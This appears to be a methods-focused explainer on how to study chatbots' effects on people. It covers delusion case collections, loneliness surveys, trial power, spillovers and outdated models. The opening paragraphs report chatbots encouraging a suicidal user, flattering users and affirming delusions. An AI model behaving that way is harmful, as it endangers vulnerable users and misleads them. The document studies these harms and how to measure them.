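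One verified conversation is enough to prove that a chatbot can encourage a suicidal user. A collection can also show how such conversations develop, for instance whether the user or the chatbot first suggested that the chatbot was conscious. Developers and doctors can use these patterns to decide which warning signs to look for, long before anyone knows how many people are affected.

The 19 cases can't show how common delusions are among users. Nobody knows how many people could have come forward, and without that number researchers can't put even an upper bound on how often a rare harm occurs. The researchers also included only logs with signs of delusion, so the presence of delusions in all 19 reflects how the cases were selected.

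The cases also can't show that chatbots caused the delusions. Someone already becoming ill may talk to a chatbot day and night because of the illness. Chatbots also flatter people who stay well, so flattery in these logs doesn't prove that it caused the harm. Researchers could collect equally long logs from people who did not develop delusions and check whether the chatbots treated them differently. Even then, the illness might have caused the difference, since a user who announces a cosmic discovery tends to get a grander reply than one who asks for a recipe.

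Such transcripts can still help researchers test newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on 677 conversation histories from 18 affected users and found that they showed the same kinds of behaviour as the older models. Using real histories makes the test more realistic than using invented conversations, but an older chatbot had helped to steer them, so the test doesn't show whether a newer one would have let the conversation get that far.

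### What public statistics can add

To estimate how common something is, researchers need to know how many people were asked, and national surveys of random samples provide this. Moore and colleagues cite surveys in which 16% of American adults said they had used AI for company and 24% had used chatbots for mental health, while an estimated 8% of British adults use AI for emotional purposes every week.

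Such figures depend heavily on the question asked. In surveys of American teenagers, 13% said they used generative AI for emotional support, but 52% said they regularly used AI for companionship. In another, 42% said that they or someone they knew had had an AI companion in the past year, so the share who had one themselves could be far lower. Surveys may also miss people with delusions, who may not respond or may not recognise their beliefs as delusions.

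Health records can reveal cases that surveys miss. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. The review could find only patients who received treatment and told their psychiatrist about a chatbot, and only if the psychiatrist wrote it down. The count would rise if doctors started asking about chatbots.

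Official totals, such as monthly hospital admissions, cover nearly everyone who is admitted but rarely record chatbot use. Small effects are also hard to detect in them. If a country has 10,000 psychiatric admissions a month, chance alone typically moves the total by about 100, and seasonal changes add more variation. An extra 50 admissions caused by chatbots would be a serious harm, but nobody would notice them in the total. Health services could make the figures far more useful by adding a question about chatbot use to the admission form, and could protect patients by publishing only the totals.

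### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

Single surveys have produced different results on how using chatbots for company relates to loneliness and well-being. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict how lonely they were. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not. Zhang and colleagues found lower well-being among people who sought company from Character.AI.

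These surveys studied different populations, but none could establish whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. If lonely people turn to chatbots for company, users will be lonelier than other people even if the chatbots do no harm, or possibly help a little. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause.

Surveying the same people several times lets researchers see which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Participants reported how often they had used chatbots for company, conversation or advice about life decisions, how isolated they had felt, and whether they had been through a major event such as a move or a breakup.

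People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Increased use also predicted more isolation in the following survey. Loneliness may therefore lead people to use chatbots, which may then make them lonelier.

A broader measure of social connection gave a different result. Feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that a few months of chatbot use would affect people's feelings of isolation more than their stable view of themselves. This explanation is reasonable, but the study measured isolation with a single question, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is stronger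 because the pattern appears with both measures.

Dropout is also a concern. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

The order of events also doesn't prove a cause. Someone who senses that a friendship is fading may start talking to a chatbot and feel isolated months later, when the friend has gone. The chatbot use came first, but the loss of the friend caused the isolation. Survey questions about major events would identify a breakup or a move, but not a friend who slowly stops calling. The randomised French trial described by Osmonbekov, which also found an increase in loneliness, avoids this problem. But it could not test whether lonely people seek out chatbots, so the surveys and the trial complement each other.

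The year-long study *Living with AI Companions* examined whether chatbots replace human company. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots had replaced friends or people with little company had turned to chatbots. The estimated link through lost company was also tiny, with each standard deviation of greater involvement with chatbots associated with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower.

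Nearly 60% of the original participants had left Prolific by the second survey, so the researchers could not invite them again. Heavy users were less likely to return than light users, and people with low well-being were more likely to return than happier people. Recording several ways to contact each participant would reduce these losses, but researchers would have to hold more personal information.

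### How communities can collect their own evidence

Public collections of conversations rarely record what users wanted or whether they got it. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents a free browser tool that lets a community, such as a school or a workplace, collect this information about its members. After a conversation with ChatGPT, a user opens the tool and fills in five fields: what happened, the purpose, how it went, a link to the conversation and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5.

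The tool collects only the conversations users submit. It identifies people by a random code instead of a name or account, and lets them view and delete their submissions at any time. But users have to create a ChatGPT link that makes the conversation available outside their account, so organisers should remind them to check the conversation for private details first.

In a two-week pilot, 26 American college students submitted 206 reports. Some links stopped working, which left 194 reports from 25 students. Two researchers read each conversation alongside the student's comments and counted it as a failure only if the comments or rating showed that the student had not achieved the goal.

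Students gave an average rating of 4.19 out of 5, yet about 23% of the conversations failed. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4 and noted that the answers were wrong "about 10% of the time". A company that looked only at the rating or length would have counted this conversation as a success.

Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% of those with a single message. Students usually write again because the first answer was inadequate, so this is another case of reverse causation. The difference is still a useful warning to developers who treat long conversations as proof that people enjoy their product.

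The failure rate applies only to the conversations these students submitted. The researchers asked them to report conversations they considered worth reflecting on, which may have favoured very good and very bad ones. The researchers also told them not to submit private conversations, so the pilot provides little evidence about emotional use. Students can't report errors they don't notice, so a confident wrong answer may count as a success.

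Communities can change the questions without rebuilding the tool. A university worried about loneliness could ask students whether they would otherwise have talked to a friend, and compare their answers over a term. Ojewale and colleagues argue that the community should decide who owns the data and be able to act on the findings. Control of the data matters especially at a university, where students are unlikely to report that a chatbot wrote their essay if their lecturers can read the reports.

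## Judging how strong a result is and how far it extends

A university that has finished a loneliness trial, or is reading someone else's, still has to decide how far to trust the result. It can check most of what matters with simple arithmetic and a few figures from the paper, such as how many people took part and how many followed the instructions.

### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect they are looking for exists. In the customary 5% test, an estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that line 80% of the time, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in total. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations, which leads to:

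people per group = 2 × 2.8² / (effect size)² ≈ 15.7 / (effect size)²

A study needs about 174 people per group to detect an effect of 0.30 SD, and nine times as many, about 1,570, to detect one of 0.10 SD.

Measuring people at the start of a study and adjusting for their scores reduces the number of participants needed. If starting and final scores have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.8 cuts 1,570 people to about 565, but a correlation of 0.5 cuts it only to about 1,180. Opinions measured ten minutes apart are usually closely correlated. Loneliness at the start and end of a first term at university may not be, because some students make friends and others don't. Long studies therefore tend to gain less from adjusting for starting scores.

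The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues was more precise than its size suggests. They recruited 625 people to detect an effect of 0.30 SD, and 500 finished. With 250 people per group, the simple formula gives 80% power only for effects of at least 0.25 SD. But the reported effect on loneliness, 0.099 SD with a p-value of 0.028, implies a standard error of about 0.045 SD, which gives 80% power for effects of at least 0.13 SD (2.8 standard errors). Using starting scores and repeated surveys had roughly halved the error. If the true effect is 0.10 SD, an experiment this precise would detect it about 60% of the time.

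A trial needs about four times as many people to detect a difference between two equal-sized subgroups as it does to detect an overall effect of the same size. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from stopping, with a p-value of 0.021. That is a good reason to test the idea again, but too little evidence to advise long-standing users differently from new ones.

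### Why small studies overstate effects

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run trials of how AI affects human performance. The trials they discussed had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, split evenly into two groups of 55, has 80% power only if the effect is at least 0.53 SD. Some effects of AI on test scores are that large, but the effects on loneliness have been much smaller.

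If the true effect were 0.10 SD, a simple comparison of two groups of 55 would be significant only if chance pushed the estimate beyond 0.37 SD in either direction, nearly four times the size of the true effect. About one in thirteen significant results would point in the wrong direction. A journal that prefers significant results would publish mainly exaggerated estimates. A large effect from a small study therefore warrants more distrust than a small effect from a large one, even if both have the same p-value.

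The same problem affects the deactivation experiment, though less severely. With a standard error of 0.045 SD, only estimates of at least 0.088 SD are significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the significant estimates from many such experiments would average about 0.11 SD, so the reported 0.10 SD could be twice the true effect.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the size of the originals. It therefore recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI and treating weaker results as "suggestive". Zhao and colleagues' result for loneliness (p = 0.028) is suggestive by that standard. They also tested loneliness and emotional state as separate hypotheses without adjusting for multiple tests. A strict adjustment would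 halve the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, which the loneliness result narrowly misses.

The stricter threshold raises the required sample by about 70%, which a developer can afford more easily than a university. The guidelines also suggest planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 SD when researchers don't know what size to expect. A team that followed this advice would probably miss effects on loneliness as small as those found so far. Teams would do better to plan for the smallest effect that would change a decision.

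A replication of the deactivation experiment with the same methods would need about 1,000 people for 80% power to detect a true effect of 0.10 SD, and about 4,000 for one of 0.05 SD.

### Being assigned a tool and using it

Researchers who have measured the effect of offering people a tool can use it to estimate the effect on those who use the tool:

effect of use = effect of assignment / difference in use between the groups

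*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports both the effect of being given an AI tool and the effect of using it regularly. The study covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom were randomly assigned a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Outlook and Word. Over six months, workers assigned a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the others. Those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had been assigned a licence saved an estimated 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of the time workers had previously spent on email. Dividing 1.3 by 3.6 shows that the licences raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points.

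The 3.6-hour figure may be too high because the calculation assumes that a licence saves time only for people who become regular users. Someone who opens Copilot one week in three may also save a little time, and the formula counts that saving as part of the regular users' savings. The 1.3-hour figure does not depend on this assumption, and it is the one an employer needs when deciding whether to buy licences.

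In the deactivation experiment, 70% of the people assigned to two weeks without AI are known to have complied fully. If the others gained nothing, the effect on those who complied would be 0.10 / 0.70, or about 0.14 SD. It would be smaller if people who used AI on one day still benefited from the other thirteen. Dividing by the compliance rate does not strengthen the evidence, because the confidence interval widens in the same proportion.

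These calculations are only as accurate as the records of who did what. To improve those records, some of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest an amnesty after the study, in which participants can report breaking the rules without penalty. Others suggest lending participants laptops that block AI services.

### What a trial with no cases can rule out

A trial that reports no serious harm among n participants is still compatible with a harm rate of up to about 3/n. If a harm affects a share p of people, the chance of seeing no cases among n participants is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

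The joint trial of ChatGPT by MIT and OpenAI had 981 participants. If none of them had developed delusions, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.3%, which would be three million people among a billion users. This limit applies only to people like the participants, who used ChatGPT for an average of about five minutes a day for four weeks. It doesn't cover people who talk to a chatbot all night, or people whom a trial excludes because they are already ill. It also holds only if the researchers know what happened to everyone who dropped out.

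Researchers would need about 30,000 participants to be 95% sure of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one person in 10,000. One case would not show that the chatbot was responsible, since some people become ill anyway. If an illness normally affects one person in 1,000 during the study and a chatbot doubles that rate, a trial needs about 23,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

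Researchers can study the same doubling with far fewer people by starting with those who are ill. In a case-control study, they compare patients with similar people who don't have the illness and ask both groups about their earlier chatbot use. If 30% of the comparison group had been heavy users and heavy use doubles the odds of the illness, about 140 people in each group would be enough. But the illness may have led to the heavy use, so researchers need records of use from before the first symptoms rather than people's memories of it.

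Trials can still contribute if they record harms in the same way. Combining ten trials of 1,000 people each, without any cases, would lower the limit from 0.3% to 0.03%. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends that researchers list possible harms beforehand, look for them equally in every group and report all of them, even when there are too few cases to be statistically significant. It also recommends watching for a higher dropout rate in one group, which may be a sign of harm.

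### Effects that pass between people

A trial that randomises individuals can miss the harm that chatbots do to users' friends. For example, having a chatbot might make a student 2 points lonelier, and students might become another 3 points lonelier if all their friends have one. If researchers give chatbots to a random half of the students, about half of each student's friends will have one, which makes students in both groups about 1.5 points lonelier. This harm cancels out when the researchers compare the groups, so they report an effect of 2 points. But giving every student a chatbot would make them 5 points lonelier than if nobody had one.

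In a market, comparing people who use a tool with people who don't can instead overstate the benefit of giving it to everyone. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studies a tool that writes cover letters for job applicants, which also changes the competition that other applicants face. If 100 people apply for ten jobs and the 50 with the tool get seven of them, the tool seems to more than double an applicant's chances. But if all 100 had the tool, there would still be only ten jobs. Employers might also pay less attention to cover letters once everyone's are good.

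Randomising whole groups, such as halls of residence, keeps most friends in the same condition but takes a larger sample. For groups of m people, researchers have to multiply the number of participants by:

1 + (m − 1) × within-group correlation

The within-group correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between groups. In halls of 50 students with a correlation of 0.05, the required sample is multiplied by 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Detecting an effect of 0.30 SD then takes about 600 students per condition instead of 174, or 12 halls with the chatbot and 12 without. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD would take about 108 halls per condition, more than almost any university has, so several universities would have to run the trial together.

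Recruiting more students per hall helps little. With a correlation of 0.05 between students in the same hall, a hall of 500 provides only about as much information as 19 students whose results are unrelated. Readers should therefore look for the number of groups as well as the number of people. For example, *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reports that the data from the Turkish trial of mathematics pupils contain 2,848 results, one for each pupil in each session, but come from only 44 classrooms. Six of the 13 classrooms that used the ordinary chat program had teachers who taught no classroom in another condition, so the program's effect there is hard to separate from the teacher's. The usual formulas can make results look too certain when there are so few classrooms, so the paper adds corrections designed for small numbers of groups.

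Researchers can also measure the effect on bystanders directly. They might randomly assign halls to three groups, giving chatbots to no students in the first, half the students in the second and every student in the third. Comparing the students without a chatbot in the second group with those in the first would show how much their neighbours' chatbots affect them. No trial of this kind can capture a change that spreads across a whole country, such as employers no longer reading cover letters.

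### Which results go out of date

By the time a study appears, the model it tested has often been replaced. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models. Of those published in 2026, 68.7% tested models at least a year old.

Randomised trials seem to lag further behind, at least in medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026. The median randomised trial that named a model used one released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. In 62% of these trials, the developer had stopped updating that family of models. Only half of the trials gave enough detail to identify the version, so nobody could repeat the others exactly even if the developer still offered the model.

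Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the testing of outdated models more on the choice of models than on the length of trials. Among studies of model families still in development, they found that the models tested in trials were no older than those in other studies. Only 22 trials fell into that category, so the evidence is thin. A model can also be current when a trial starts but discontinued by the time the paper comes out, so a slow trial can look like a poor choice of model.

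A result from an old model can still be useful. Iacono (2026) argues in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* that readers should judge separately whether each claim is out of date. Accuracy scores, rankings and claims about what AI cannot do may change with the next release. Findings about trust, learning or how people organise their work often last longer, though they always depend partly on the model. Iacono offers this as a proposal and has not tested how fast each kind of claim goes out of date.

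The table applies the distinction to findings from earlier sections.

| Finding | What it mainly depends on | How a newer model could change it |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up programmers | The model's skill | Greatly, as METR's estimates changed within a year |
| Patients leave out symptoms when they consult a chatbot | Human habits | Only if it asks better questions |
| People ask a chatbot instead of a relative or colleague | Habits and convenience | The effect may grow as the chatbot can do more |
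| Pupils copy answers and then do worse in an exam | Habits and the program's design | More correct answers might encourage more copying |

A trial that compares several versions of a model can provide some evidence on whether an effect comes from a particular version or from repeated use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, participants felt closer to the model and disclosed more to it as the sessions went on. Several of the study's effects were similar in every experimental group, which suggests that repeated use caused them. Getting used to the study could have had the same result, and only a group without a chatbot could rule that out.

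Careless wording can make an old result look current. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in its audit of model evaluations drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A reader can correct this by adding the model's name and the date. For example, "AI does not help patients" becomes a claim about three models that members of the British public used in 2024.

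### Repeating trials as models change

Researchers can rerun a benchmark overnight, but repeating a trial requires recruiting new people. METR (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners did laboratory work for eight weeks, some with AI and some with only the internet. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. Four leading models came out during the trial. METR proposes either running such trials about twice a year, with benchmarks filling the gaps, or keeping one trial open and recruiting new participants whenever a model is released. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding a model to an existing trial is fairly cheap.

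Researchers running a continuous trial should compare models among people who join in the same period. They could keep the previous model in the trial for a few months after adding a new one, and randomly assign new participants to one or the other.

In some fields, hardly anyone is willing to work without AI. The forum post *Cyborg evals* suggests comparing people who use current models with people who use the next generation, as METR has since done in a pilot. When researchers add up the results of such comparisons across several generations, the errors build up. If each of five results has a standard error of 0.05 SD, their sum has a standard error of about 0.11 SD.

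Bin Tareaf and colleagues propose treating the model as a replaceable part of the trial. Researchers would name the newest model when they register their plan and switch when a better one comes out. The trial would then measure the effect of having an up-to-date assistant, which is what a university provides when it buys a subscription, but it would provide less evidence about any single model. A long trial can partly compensate by comparing results across its rounds. The university trial of instructor-designed tools, for instance, ran in three successive semesters, with preregistered evaluations in 55 classes.

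A small rerun may be enough to recheck a claim about a model's skill. Iacono suggests that researchers choose a few revealing cases in advance, such as difficult or dangerous ones, and repeat them when a major new version appears. For the medical trial, for example, they could give a new model the opening messages that patients wrote and check whether it asks for the missing symptoms. The old result probably still holds unless the model asks for them, in which case the researchers have a reason to pay for a new trial.

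Researchers can best measure slow changes in outcomes such as loneliness with a standing panel, a large group of people they survey for years. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) recommends combining trials, field studies and simulated users because each has gaps that the others can fill. A panel makes this easier, since researchers can follow everyone's habits and randomly invite some members to try a new chatbot or give one up. They also need fewer participants because they already have several baseline measurements for each person.

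Panels are expensive to maintain. If 20% of members leave after each survey, only 41% remain after four, so researchers have to keep recruiting. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) also warns that diary and panel studies are hard to scale up and that their results usually come too late to influence how developers train a model. A public body could pay for a panel shared by many research teams, much as governments pay for long-running health surveys.

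### A checklist applied to the Copilot trial

The table applies the checks to the trial by Dillon and colleagues.

| Question | How to check | Copilot trial |
|---|---|---|
| What did the control group have? | Read the methods section | Their usual tools, which could include ChatGPT |
| How small an effect could it detect? | √(15.7 / people per group) | About 0.07 SD, before adjusting for earlier behaviour |
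| Is the effect that of assignment or of use? | Divide one by the other | 1.3 hours a week for assignment, 3.6 for regular use |
| How common could an unseen harm be? | 3 / people observed, if there were no cases | No limit, because the data record time and activity, not harm |
| Could effects pass between people? | Find out how many of their contacts had the tool | The median worker had one close colleague with access |
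| Would a newer model change the result? | Find the dates and version | Probably for email, since the trial ran in 2023 and 2024 |
| Who controlled the study? | Ask who paid, recruited, held the data and analysed it | Microsoft recruited the firms, held the data and employed three of the four authors |

The trial has a large sample but weak independence. Its most interesting limitation is that only about 12% of the median worker's team had access to Copilot. The tool changed how long people spent on email, which they can decide alone, but not how long they spent in meetings, which they have to arrange with others. Meeting time might change if a whole department had access, and this could be tested by randomising departments.

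*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a final test: write the claim as one sentence that names the people, the comparison, the effect and the period. For this trial, the sentence could be "Among office workers at 66 large firms that volunteered to try Copilot early, being assigned a licence cut time spent on email by about 1.3 hours a week over six months, compared with keeping their existing tools." The same data cannot support such a sentence for the claim that Copilot makes companies more productive, because the researchers could not see what the workers wrote or what they achieved in the time they saved.
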